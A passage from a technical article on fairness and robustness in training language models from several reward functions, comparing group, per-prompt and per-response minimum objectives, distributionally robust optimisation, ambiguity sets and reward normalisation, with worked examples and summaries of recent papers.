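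Now replace the citizens with two groups, and the good with a response that scores 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Always favouring the same group has a group value of 0, and tossing a coin has a group value of 0.5. The group objective therefore agrees with Diamond. The per-response value is 0 in both cases, because every possible response leaves one group with nothing. (The agreement with Diamond is only partial. If a third group scores 0 on both responses, its average stays lowest and the group objective is indifferent to the coin toss as well.)

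*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) explains why a class of theories cannot avoid the indifference. Its example is a single donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. The per-response objective values each outcome without regard to its chance of happening and then combines those values, and no theory that does this can prefer the lottery.

A common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson trace to the philosopher John Broome, is to count fairness as part of the outcome. Receiving a kidney after a fair draw would then be a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism. An ordinary reward model can't represent this difference because it scores only a prompt and a response, so the same text gets the same score whether the policy produces it always or half the time.

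Some people care about both kinds of equality. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, imagines a man who finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to toss a coin for it with his brother. The toss equalises their chances, but one brother will still miss the game. Saito values a lottery over payoffs x as

δ U(E[x]) + (1 − δ) E[U(x)],

where U reduces a person's own payoff for envy of those who have more and guilt towards those who have less. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equality of opportunity, and 1 − δ is the weight on equality of outcome.

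With two people, U equals the lower of the two payoffs when the weight on envy is 0 and the weight on guilt is 1. Saito's formula then becomes a weighted average of the reward parts of the two objectives, with weight δ on the group objective and 1 − δ on the per-response objective. A developer could train on this mixture. In the three-response example, the compromise response C has probability 0.16 at δ = 1, 0.69 at δ = 0.5 and 0.96 at δ = 0.

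Some evidence suggests that people value a fair chance. Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 subjects could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let chance decide with equal odds. A quarter let chance decide. However, the subjects were dividing their own money, so the result is only weak evidence of what users would want from a language model.

### Objections to each side

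*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives an example against the ex ante approach. Suppose climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse, and both outcomes are far worse overall than no climate change. If each person's expected welfare stays the same, an ex ante egalitarian has to call climate change harmless while knowing that the outcome will be far worse.

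The group objective has the same feature. In the three-response example, ignoring the penalty, always answering A and always answering B each have a group value of 0, always answering C has a value of 0.4, and tossing a coin between A and B has a value of 0.5. The group objective therefore ranks the coin toss above C, although it ranks both A and B below C.

Ex post egalitarians have the opposite difficulty. Both groups expect 0.5 from the coin toss and 0.4 from C, so both would choose the toss beforehand, but the per-response objective selects C. Fleurbaey reports that defenders of the ex post approach reply that expected utilities leave out the inequality that exists once the outcome is settled.

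Fleurbaey also objects that ex post methods that add up a curved function of each person's welfare impose extra risk aversion even when everyone is sure to end up equal. The per-response objective avoids this because, when all groups agree on each response's reward, the lowest reward is the shared one and the objective reduces to ordinary RLHF. It belongs to the class that Fleurbaey recommends, which averages the "equally distributed equivalent" of each outcome, the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it. When only the worst-off matter, that level is the lowest reward. Fleurbaey criticises mixtures of ex ante and ex post criteria, such as Saito's, for combining the drawbacks of both.

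Coin tosses also raise a worry about consistency. If a toss is fairer than simply giving the prize to the winner, it might seem fairer to toss again after each result, without end. According to Fleurbaey, Epstein and Segal answer that later decisions may take past ones into account, so one toss is enough.

### One use or many

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a system on several rewards at once, has names for the two orders of operation. Let G be the list of total rewards from one run of a policy, and let u be a utility function that turns it into a single number. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) means u(E[G]), which averages first. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) means E[u(G)], which applies the utility function first. If a run is one response and u is the minimum, SER is the reward part of the group objective and ESR is the reward part of the per-response objective.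 *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the two criteria lead to the same policies when u is linear.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which SER and ESR rank two actions differently. The risky action leads to rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the safe action always leads to (1, 1). The utility function multiplies the two rewards. If we ignore a discount factor common to both actions, the risky action scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 under SER and 0 under ESR, while the safe action scores 1 under both. Using the minimum instead of the product gives the same rankings.

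The survey recommends SER when the same user runs the policy many times and the rewards accumulate. It recommends ESR when the policy will run only a few times or when each run serves a different user. The *Practical Guide* gives a similar example of a commuter. SER is suitable if the employer is flexible, because early days make up for late ones, but ESR is better if the employer fines every late arrival.

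"Many times" can mean a fairly large number. If a person cares about both r_1 and r_2 and judges a service by the lower of the two running totals, a fair toss between A and B at each request gives an expected lower total, per response, of 0 after one response, 0.25 after two and 0.38 after ten. It first exceeds the steady 0.4 from C at the sixteenth response. A chatbot developer must therefore also decide whether the outcome that matters is a single reply, a conversation or months of use. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) lists a third placement of u alongside SER and ESR, in which u applies to each individual reward and the results accumulate.

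This advice needs care when the reward functions belong to different groups. In the survey's setting, one user cares about every reward. A person who chats privately with a model usually belongs to one group, so the lowest score for the reply may come from people who will never read it. If the policy chooses A or B with equal probability for each user, half of each group gets the reply it wanted. The groups fare equally, but members of the same group fare differently by chance.

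The minimum over groups does not measure that inequality. To protect unlucky users, a developer can apply a concave function to each group's reward before averaging, so that a very bad reply counts for more than a very good one. If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can give each user the suitable reply and avoid the lottery.

The case for the per-response objective is stronger when all the groups read the same text, such as a public notice or a shared summary, or when the reader's group is unknown and a mismatch would do serious harm. The *Practical Guide* remarks that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines, and the fairness of the draw would matter little to a patient who received the wrong one.

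Even the per-response objective does not make every response tolerable to everyone. It maximises an average, so enough good responses can outweigh a rare terrible one. The *Practical Guide* gives the example of a reservoir controller that has some chance of opening the gates and flooding a town, and rules out such a policy however good the other outcomes are. A developer with a similar concern needs a hard limit on the worst response in addition to either objective.

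Favouring a compromise response can also leave every group worse off. Suppose C scored only 0.1 with each group instead of 0.4. At β = 0.1 the per-response policy would still answer C 58% of the time, and each group would average 0.27, compared with 0.50 under the group policy. C might, for example, be a bland answer to a contested question that nobody objects to but nobody finds useful.

Sometimes no compromise between groups is necessary. In a film-review task that Chakraborty and colleagues use, the majority wants positive reviews and hardly cares about length, while the minority wants short reviews and hardly cares about sentiment, so a short positive review satisfies both groups.

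The group objective can also balance the groups without a lottery, by always taking one side on some prompts and the other side on the rest. Diamond's defence, that everyone had a fair chance, then does not apply to any single prompt. If each group should do tolerably on every topic, the per-prompt objective is better, because it permits a lottery between responses but does not let a gain on one prompt offset a loss on another.

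| Situation | Objective | What its value bounds from below | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ensemble with errors that vary between responses | Per-response | True reward, if some member does not overrate each response | Avoids good responses on which the members disagree |
| Rival reward functions, one of them correct throughout | Group | True reward | The bound can fail if every candidate is partly wrong |
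| Groups of people, with many separate uses | Group | Every group's average reward | Single replies may suit only one group |
| Groups of people who need fair treatment on every topic | Per-prompt | The lowest group average on each prompt, averaged over prompts | Less room for trade-offs between topics |
| One text for all groups, or serious harm from a mismatch | Per-response | The average reward of whichever group likes each response least | Bland compromises |

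## Distributionally robust optimisation behind both objectives

Both objectives are cases of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which maximises expected performance under the worst distribution in a chosen set, the ambiguity set. DRO looks for the policy π that attains

max_π min_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ f(π,z) ],

where 𝒬 is the ambiguity set, z is a random data point and f is the score. The developer moves first, and an adversary who has seen π answers with a distribution Q from 𝒬. If the true distribution belongs to 𝒬, the policy's real expected score can't fall below the value of the game. Enlarging 𝒬 makes that condition easier to meet, but it can only lower the value.

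Rewards fit this form if we score a policy π by drawing a prompt x, a response y from π and an index k, then recording r_k(x,y). The adversary controls only how k is drawn, and the two objectives differ in whether that draw may depend on x and y.

### Mixtures, divergence balls and Wasserstein balls

Suppose the data of group k follow a distribution P_k. The simplest ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups:

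{ Σ_k λ_k P_k : λ_k ≥ 0, Σ_k λ_k = 1 }.

As with weights on reward functions, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group. This set assumes that the developer knows which data came from which group and that future users will be some mixture of the same, unchanged groups. It does not protect a group that is missing from the data.

A divergence ball needs no group labels. It contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the observed distribution P:

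{ Q : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }, where D(Q‖P) = E_P[ φ(Q(z)/P(z)) ].

Taking φ(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and φ(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance. In each case the adversary can reweight the data but cannot add examples that P never produces.

The choice of φ determines how the adversary reweights the examples. With total variation, it moves a share ρ of the total probability from the examples with the lowest loss to the example with the highest. With chi-squared, if the ball is small enough that no probability would become negative, the worst expected loss is the mean loss plus √ρ times its standard deviation. With KL, the weights grow exponentially with the loss. The soft minimum that Hahami and colleagues use also comes from this exponential weighting.

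Radii cannot be compared across divergences. Suppose a policy scores 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the adversary lowers the probability of a 1 to 0.1. The new distribution is 0.40 away in total variation, 0.64 in chi-squared and 0.37 in KL.

A divergence ball is also an imprecise way to protect a minority. If a minority supplies 20% of the data, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.8 in total variation, or 4 in chi-squared, to contain the distribution made up of that minority alone. That ball also contains the distribution concentrated on any other fifth of the data, including the fifth with the most labelling mistakes. Group labels let a developer exclude those other distributions.

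A Wasserstein ball measures how far probability has to travel. Let d(z,z') be a distance between data points. The type-p Wasserstein distance is

W_p(P,Q) = ( min E[ d(z,z')^p ] )^(1/p),

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing a draw z from P with a draw z' from Q. The ball { Q : W_p(P,Q) ≤ ρ } can contain examples that nobody has observed, as long as they lie near observed ones. Everything then depends on whether d measures a meaningful difference. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, a method for training on preference data, define the distance between two comparisons as the sum of three differences: in the responses' features, in the reward gap and in the label. Reversing a label, coded 0 or 1, therefore costs 1. With p = 1, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary reverse 5% of the labels, or change the reward gap of every comparison by 0.05.

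The worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball can be large even when the radius is tiny. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives the example of a loss that is 0 at one point and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at that point. The worst-case expected loss is 0 when the radius is zero and 1 for any positive radius, because the adversary can move all the data by an arbitrarily small distance. A divergence ball around the same data contains no other distribution, whatever its radius.

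### The convex hull and the rectangular hull

An ambiguity set can also consist of reward functions. Under the group objective, a distribution over k with weights λ is equivalent to the single reward function Σ_k λ_k r_k. As λ varies, these weighted averages form the convex hull of r_1 to r_K, and the group objective takes its worst case over that hull.

Under the per-response objective, the weights may change with every prompt and response. The adversary can therefore use any reward function r that satisfies

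min_k r_k(x,y) ≤ r(x,y) ≤ max_k r_k(x,y)

for every x and y. These functions make up the rectangular hull. It contains the convex hull and usually much else. For the per-prompt objective, the weights can vary with x but must be the same for all responses to one prompt, which gives a set between the two.

In the earlier example with three responses, r_1 = (1, 0, 0.4) and r_2 = (0, 1, 0.4). The convex hull contains the functions (λ, 1 − λ, 0.4) with λ between 0 and 1, so the rewards of A and B always add up to 1. The rectangular hull contains every function (a, b, 0.4) with a and b between 0 and 1. If we plot a against b, the convex hull is a diagonal of the unit square and the rectangular hull is the whole square. The per-response adversary uses the corner (0, 0, 0.4), which gives both A and B a reward of 0, although no group or ensemble member assigns these rewards.

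The number of such combinations doubles with each prompt-response pair on which two reward functions disagree. With 20 of these pairs, the rectangular hull has 2^20 corners, just over a million, while the convex hull has two. A combination of the lowest scores may well be close to the truth if the reward functions are noisy estimates, but if they represent different groups' preferences, it describes a person who always sides with whichever group likes the response least.

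The hulls also show which additions to a set of reward functions affect each policy. Suppose a developer adds r_3 = (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) to the example. It lies inside the rectangular hull, so the lowest score of each response stays the same and the per-response policy doesn't change. But it lies outside the convex hull, and at β = 0.1 the worst-case weights for the group objective shift entirely to r_3, which raises the probability of C under the group policy from 0.16 to 0.91. Adding (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) instead would change neither policy, because it is the average of r_1 and r_2.

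### When a minimum may pass through an average

The per-response objective has its minimum inside the average, whereas DRO has the minimum outside. The interchange theorem connects the two forms. Let u be a rule that picks a reward function for every prompt and response, and let 𝒰 be the set of rules that the adversary may use. Then

E[ min_{u ∈ 𝒰} r_{u(x,y)}(x,y) ] ≤ min_{u ∈ 𝒰} E[ r_{u(x,y)}(x,y) ].

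*Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (Dommel and Pichler, 2021) gives a short proof of a more general version. The inequality holds without any special condition, for the same reason that the per-response value never exceeds the group value.

Equality holds if 𝒰 is decomposable, meaning that for any u_1 and u_2 in 𝒰 and any set A of prompt-response pairs, the reward function that equals u_1 on A and u_2 elsewhere is also in 𝒰. If 𝒰 is finite, we can group the pairs by which reward function gives them the lowest score, then define a new function that uses the lowest-scoring one on each group. This function is in 𝒰 because it takes only finitely many splices to build. It attains the minimum for every pair, so its average equals the left side. Dommel and Pichler handle infinite classes by taking a limit.

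If 𝒰 contains every rule, it is decomposable, and the per-response objective equals the worst case over the rectangular hull. If 𝒰 contains only the K constant rules, each of which always picks the same reward function, splicing two of them gives a rule that is not constant, so the minimum has to stay outside the average, as in the group objective. If 𝒰 contains the rules that depend only on the prompt, they can be spliced along sets of prompts, so the minimum can move inside the average over prompts but not inside the average over responses.

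(Dommel and Pichler's own definition requires splicing only along sets that the rules in 𝒰 can distinguish. Constant rules satisfy that definition trivially, but they fail a further condition of the theorem, that the rules must between them distinguish every value of the random input.)

Decomposability is sufficient but not necessary, since the two sides are also equal when one reward function is lowest on every response. Bùi and Combettes (2023), in *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions*, prove a very general version of the theorem that unifies several earlier ones.

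The same theorem makes Wasserstein problems manageable. Zhang, Yang and Gao show that the worst expected loss over a ball of positive radius ρ equals

min_{τ ≥ 0} { τρ^p + E_P[ sup_{z'} ( f(z') − τ d(z,z')^p ) ] },

where f is now a loss and sup is the least upper bound. They prove that this formula holds if and only if the interchange is valid for every positive τ. The number τ acts as a price for moving data. In the original problem, all the data points share one budget, so moving one of them further leaves less for the others. Once the price is set, the adversary can decide where to move each point without considering the rest.

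### Rectangularity in robust Markov decision processes

The word "rectangular" comes from research on sequential decisions. In a Markov decision process, a system moves between states, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. In a robust version, an adversary picks these probabilities from an ambiguity set. The set is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately for each state-action pair. It is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately for each state but may have to link its choices for different actions in that state. If states correspond to prompts and actions to responses, the per-response objective is sa-rectangular and the per-prompt objective is s-rectangular. The group objective is generally neither, because it links the adversary's choices across all prompts.

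*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example to show why the distinction matters. From a starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state with probability 1 − p. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start.

If the adversary can choose any p between 0 and 1, it sets p = 0 against a policy that always takes action 1, and the system never reaches the good state. Against a policy that always takes action 2, it sets p = 1 with the same result. Every policy that always takes the same action in the same state therefore guarantees a total reward of zero. A policy that chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, this policy guarantees a total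 reward of 2.37, half of what a developer could get by knowing that p was 1.

Both actions depend on the same value p, so whatever makes one bad makes the other good. An sa-rectangular adversary can choose separately for each action and send both to the bad state, so every policy gets zero, including the coin toss. The diagonal and the square in the three-response example differ in the same way. Randomising protects a policy only when the adversary has to choose before seeing the action.

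Grand-Clément explains that with either kind of rectangularity, one can compute optimal policies efficiently by adapting the standard algorithms for ordinary decision processes. This is a much weaker reason to assume rectangularity in preference training. When a whole response counts as one action, the group objective is tractable in principle without rectangularity, because finding its worst-case weights is a convex problem in K variables. The better reasons to use the per-response objective are therefore its guarantee and its simplicity in training.

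### Confidence sets for a linear reward

Ensembles and groups supply a finite list of reward functions. Statistical estimation can supply an infinite set instead. Suppose that r(x,y) = θ·e(x,y), where e(x,y) is a vector of features and θ is a vector of unknown coefficients with estimate θ̂. A standard confidence set is the ellipsoid

{ θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ b² }.

The matrix Σ measures how much the data reveal about each direction of θ, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data cover well.

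*Derivation.* For a feature vector v, define ‖v‖ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), which is large when v points in a poorly covered direction. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives (θ − θ̂)·v ≥ −b‖v‖ for every θ in the ellipsoid. The coefficients θ̂ − bΣ⁻¹v/‖v‖ attain this bound, so the lowest possible reward is

θ̂·v − b‖v‖.

The two penalties derived earlier for a ball therefore still apply with this new definition of length. The penalty is b E‖e(x,y)‖ if the adversary chooses θ separately for each response, and b‖E e(x,y)‖, which is never larger, if it chooses θ once for the whole policy. AdvPO uses an ellipsoid of this kind, with Σ calculated from the features of the reward model's training data.

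Suppose two equally likely responses have feature vectors of length 1 that are orthogonal in this norm (vᵀ Σ⁻¹ w = 0), so that an error about one gives no information about the other. The per-response penalty is b. The average vector has length √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, so the penalty for the set as a whole is about 0.71b. With m mutually orthogonal responses, the per-response penalty stays at b, but the whole-set penalty falls to b/√m, which is about 0.32b for ten responses and 0.10b for a hundred. The per-response penalty uses a separate worst-case θ for each response, while the whole-set penalty uses one θ for all of them, and no single θ in the ellipsoid can be the worst case for every response.

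A larger penalty does not necessarily change the policy more. If every response to a prompt has a feature vector of length 1, the per-response method subtracts b from all their rewards, which leaves the policy unchanged. It changes the policy only for prompts where some responses are more uncertain than others. The whole-set penalty can change the policy even when all the lengths are equal, because it is smaller when probability is spread over responses with unrelated errors.

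As before, the rectangular hull is larger than the ellipsoid. It contains every reward function within b‖e(x,y)‖ of the estimate at each response, and most of these are not linear in the features. If the developer trusts the linear model, the whole-set penalty is smaller and still gives a valid guarantee. If the features leave out something that matters, some of the extra functions in the hull become relevant.

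### Reward functions correlated with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use another non-rectangular set, which contains all reward functions that have a fixed correlation with a known proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. The adversary may disagree with the proxy on any response, but a larger disagreement on some responses leaves less room for disagreement on others.

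Let s(x,y) be the proxy reward, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π0, and let c be the correlation. If the candidate rewards R are scaled in the same way, the ambiguity set is

{ R : E_π0[R] = 0, E_π0[R²] = 1, E_π0[R s] = c }.

Liu and colleagues solve the adversary's problem with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route to the same answer.

*Derivation.* Write R = c s + √(1 − c²) u, where u has mean 0 and variance 1 under π0 and is uncorrelated with s. The adversary controls only u. The average of u under π equals its average under π0 after weighting by the ratio L = π/π0. To make this as low as possible, the adversary points u against the part of L that neither a constant nor s can explain, which is L − 1 − E_π[s]·s. The variance of that part is χ²(π‖π0) − E_π[s]². The worst average reward is therefore

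c E_π[s] − √(1 − c²) √( χ²(π‖π0) − E_π[s]² ).

If the true reward is in the set, this is a lower bound on how much π improves on π0, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The bound requires π to avoid responses that π0 never gives, because the correlation does not constrain their rewards and the adversary can make them arbitrarily low.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely under π0, their scaled proxy rewards are (1.22, −1.22, 0), and c = 0.4. Only two reward functions, (1.14, 0.16, −1.30) and (−0.16, −1.14, 1.30), then satisfy the conditions. Always answering A maximises the proxy, but it scores 0.16 below the reference policy if the second function is the true one. Answering A two-thirds of the time and C one-third guarantees an improvement of 0.33 under either function. The lowest scores for each response, taken separately, are (−0.16, −1.14, −1.30), so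 the best guarantee against a per-response adversary is −0.16, which comes from always answering A. The rectangular hull here discards the information that makes a guaranteed improvement possible.

An earlier method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of √χ²(π‖π0) from the proxy reward. Dividing Liu and colleagues' formula by c, to compare the two on the scaled proxy, gives its penalty a weight of √(1 − c²)/c, whereas ORPO's weight is √(1 − c²). At c = 0.4 these weights are 2.29 and 0.92. Liu and colleagues' formula also subtracts E_π[s]² from the divergence, so it gives a smaller penalty to movement that raises the proxy than to movement unrelated to it.

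Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes, and RLHF. In the RLHF test, the proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters and the "true" reward from one with 8 billion. They trained each policy with five random seeds. They report that their policies had competitive true rewards and better worst-case returns than ORPO. In RLHF, a reward ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than their method.

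The worst-case comparison favours their method because it measures the quantity that the method maximises. They also chose c for each environment, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, to get the best worst-case return. They left out trajectories that reached states and actions the reference policy never visits, where the worst case would be unbounded, and instead reported how often such trajectories occurred.

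Part of the gain also came from better estimation of the ratio L, for which the method uses a separate network. ORPO itself became more robust when Liu and colleagues trained its network for longer. In a fairer test, they sampled 1,000 linear reward functions at each of several correlations, without retraining the policies. Their main method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments.

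They also tried a smaller ambiguity set, in which the reward must be a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. This variant did best when the worst-case reward used the proxy's features. It did less well when the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training. A smaller set allows a better guarantee only if the true reward satisfies the assumption used to define the set.

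### Ambiguity in the preference data

Several recent methods put the ambiguity one step earlier, in the data. They usually train a single reward model or policy, and the adversary changes the prompts, responses or labels.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) let an adversary choose any distribution within a total variation ball around the training distribution. When they train the reward model, the adversary reweights the comparisons to make the loss as high as possible. When they train the policy, it reweights the prompts to make the reward minus the KL penalty as low as possible. They also apply the method to DPO, where the adversary again reweights the comparisons.

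In practice, the adversary works on one batch at a time. In a batch of ten comparisons with ρ = 0.4, it removes the four easiest and raises the weight of the hardest from 10% to 50%. With ρ = 1, it gives all the weight to the hardest. During policy training, the algorithm draws one response per prompt and computes the weights from the scores of those responses. It can therefore give a high weight to an ordinary prompt that received a bad response by chance, although in the formula the weights depend only on each prompt's average. This moves training towards the per-response objective, as also happens when code estimates group averages from very small batches.

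Mandal and colleagues trained a base model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons between a better and a worse response. They tested the DPO policies on comparisons from three sources, of which only Unified-Feedback resembles the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Radius ρ | Reward model: RewardBench average | Reward model: reasoning tasks | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH Alignment | DPO: MT-Bench |
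|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 61.2 |
| 0.4 | 74.7 | 76.3 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| 0.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 65.6 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| 1.0 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 56.5 | 64.7 |

The best reward model, at ρ = 0.4, gained 2.9 points on average, but almost all of this came from the reasoning tasks. Within those, one subset rose from 47.7 to 71.1, and none of the other six changed by more than about 3 points. The gains therefore look more like a large improvement on one kind of problem than general protection against unfamiliar data. DPO also improved on Unified-Feedback, where there was no distribution shift. This may be because extra weight on hard examples helps training whatever the test distribution.

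Mandal and colleagues also applied adversarial weights to PPO, training on 5,000 items. With the best radius for each benchmark, accuracy rose from 66.2 to 69.0 on HHH Alignment and from 59.8 to 64.7 on MT-Bench. That radius was 0.6 for HHH Alignment and 0.1 for MT-Bench, so a developer could not have found it without test data from the new distribution.

Sahu and Wells let the adversary alter the whole distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels within a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. They build on REBEL, a method that replaces reinforcement learning with regression. For each pair of responses, REBEL fits the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference between the responses' rewards. The robust version minimises the worst-case expected squared error of that fit. In tests on emotional tone, several objectives at once, and helpful and harmless dialogue, they report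 better worst-case performance than earlier robust methods.

Their main theoretical result is that the radius of the ball affects how fast the error in the policy's parameters shrinks. With n comparisons, a linear reward and a log-linear policy, the error can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2), the usual rate for methods without robustness, but only if the radius shrinks so fast that the ball eventually fails to contain the true distribution. If the radius stays large enough to contain it, the worst-case rate slows to n^(−1/4). At that rate, sixteen times as much data halves the error instead of cutting it to a quarter.

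For reweighting K known groups, they suggest a chi-squared radius equal to a critical value of the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by the number of comparisons, n. With five groups and 95% coverage, the radius is 0.0095 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.00095 for 10,000. This allows for sampling error in the groups' shares of the data, but is far too small to let the adversary concentrate on one group, so it does not replace the group objective.

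Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that letting the adversary change the whole distribution makes training too cautious, because the adversary can put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and more data reduces the uncertainty about them, but disagreement and inconsistency in the labels remain. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the labels.

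For each comparison, let q be the estimated probability that people prefer the first response. The adversary may replace it with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / ( q(1 − q) ) ≤ ρ.

The loss is linear in p, so the adversary moves p as far as possible in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes p to q ± √(ρq(1 − q)), or to 0 or 1 if that value falls outside [0, 1]. At ρ = 0.04, a probability of 0.5 can move by 0.10, one of 0.9 by 0.06 and one of 0.99 by 0.02. If a single vote is recorded as q = 0 or q = 1, the probability can't move at all, so the method needs graded estimates of preference.

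Kim and colleagues show that the robust loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on confidence. Apart from the limits at 0 and 1, the penalty is √(ρq(1 − q)) |h|, where h is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. If the policy could fit each comparison separately, it would learn a preference probability of 0.84 when the data indicate 0.9. For q between about 0.40 and 0.60, the best fit is h = 0, so the policy would learn no preference.

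This ambiguity set is rectangular across comparisons, because the adversary can shift each label probability without affecting its options for the others. In the worst case, all the labels are therefore wrong in the most harmful direction at once. Kim and colleagues limit this pessimism by keeping each shift small. The rectangular set also gives the worst case a closed form, which adds almost no computation to training.

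Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a standard preference benchmark, and on a simulation of a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation. In the simulation, a language model turns instructions, such as a request to focus on young mothers with low incomes, into a reward function that determines who receives a limited number of phone calls. They report that DPO-PRO was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions. Noisy labels are the kind of error that the method's ambiguity set describes, but its adversary cannot change the prompts, so these tests don't show how well DPO-PRO would handle new kinds of prompt.

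## Putting reward functions on a common scale

Taking the minimum of several reward functions makes sense only if a score of 0.4 means the same thing in each. Rewards learned from comparisons do not meet this condition, because the data fix each Bradley-Terry reward r_k(x,y) only up to a constant C_k(x) for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if the members of an ensemble have different constants, their minimum or median is meaningless.

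These constants are harmless when there is only one reward function. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this in a test on helpfulness, where subtracting a constant for each prompt left the results of RLHF unchanged.

### What a shift or a change of scale does

In the earlier example, three responses are equally likely under π0, with β = 0.1, r_1 = (1, 0, 0.4) and r_2 = (0, 1, 0.4). Adding 1 to every entry of r_2 gives (1, 2, 1.4), which predicts the same choices. But r_1 is now no higher than r_2 on any response, so its average is no higher under any policy. Both objectives therefore reduce to ordinary RLHF on r_1, and both policies answer A 99.7% of the time.

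The table shows this case and some milder changes. Each cell gives the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Second reward function | Per-response policy | Group policy |
|---|---|---|
| r_2 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| r_2 + 0.5 | 0.73, 0.00, 0.27 | 0.68, 0.18, 0.13 |
| r_2 + 1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 2 × r_2 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 |
| ½ × r_2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 0.24, 0.56, 0.19 |

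Comparisons provide some information about scale. Doubling a reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the predicted chance that people choose the better response from 73% to 88%, so we can distinguish the two gaps using the data. However, comparisons measure how consistently people choose rather than how much they care.

Doubling r_2 shifts the group policy towards A, because the people r_2 represents now reach a given average reward with fewer B responses. If their scores were negative, doubling them would lower the average and shift the policy towards B. The per-response policy stays the same here only because the lower-scoring response under each reward function scores exactly zero.

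The group objective averages over prompts before it takes the minimum, so each reward function's constants affect it only through their average over prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts both offer the three responses above, and r_2 is 1 too high on the first prompt and 1 too low on the second. The group policy doesn't change, but the per-response policy answers A on the first prompt and B on the second. A developer who uses the per-response or per-prompt objective therefore has to get the constants right for every prompt.

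### Subtracting the mean

The simplest remedy is to replace each reward by

r_k(x,y) − E_π0[ r_k(x,·) ],

its difference from the average reward of the reference policy's responses to that prompt. Any constant C_k(x) raises both terms equally and disappears. In the shifted example the two averages are 0.47 and 1.47. Subtracting them gives (0.53, −0.47, −0.07) and (−0.47, 0.53, −0.07), which restores both original policies. Zero now means "as good as the reference policy on this prompt".

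A developer has to centre each reward function before taking the minimum, because the minimum excludes the shifted r_2 and centring the lowest score afterwards can't bring it back. The average must also come from a fixed policy. If the developer subtracts the current policy's own average, every reward function averages zero at every step of training, and the group objective has no differences to compare.

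In practice, the average is estimated from samples. With 64 responses per prompt, its standard error is one eighth of the rewards' standard deviation, and this error remains as a small constant offset.

Centring misleads when the reference policy already treats groups unequally, because it takes that treatment as equal. Suppose π0 answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and one group scores the responses (1, 0) while the other scores them (0, 1). If these scores are comparable, the group policy at β = 0.1 gives each response half the time. After centring, the group policy still gives A 90% of the time, because any change would make one group worse off than it was under π0.

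Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the constant while training the reward model, by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))². The penalty pulls the rewards for each prompt towards zero, so the average response in the preference data gets a reward of roughly zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not need this correction.

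Barla and colleagues, whose pessimistic ensemble takes a minimum over DPO policies, also use the dataset as their zero point. For each member π_k and prompt, they compute

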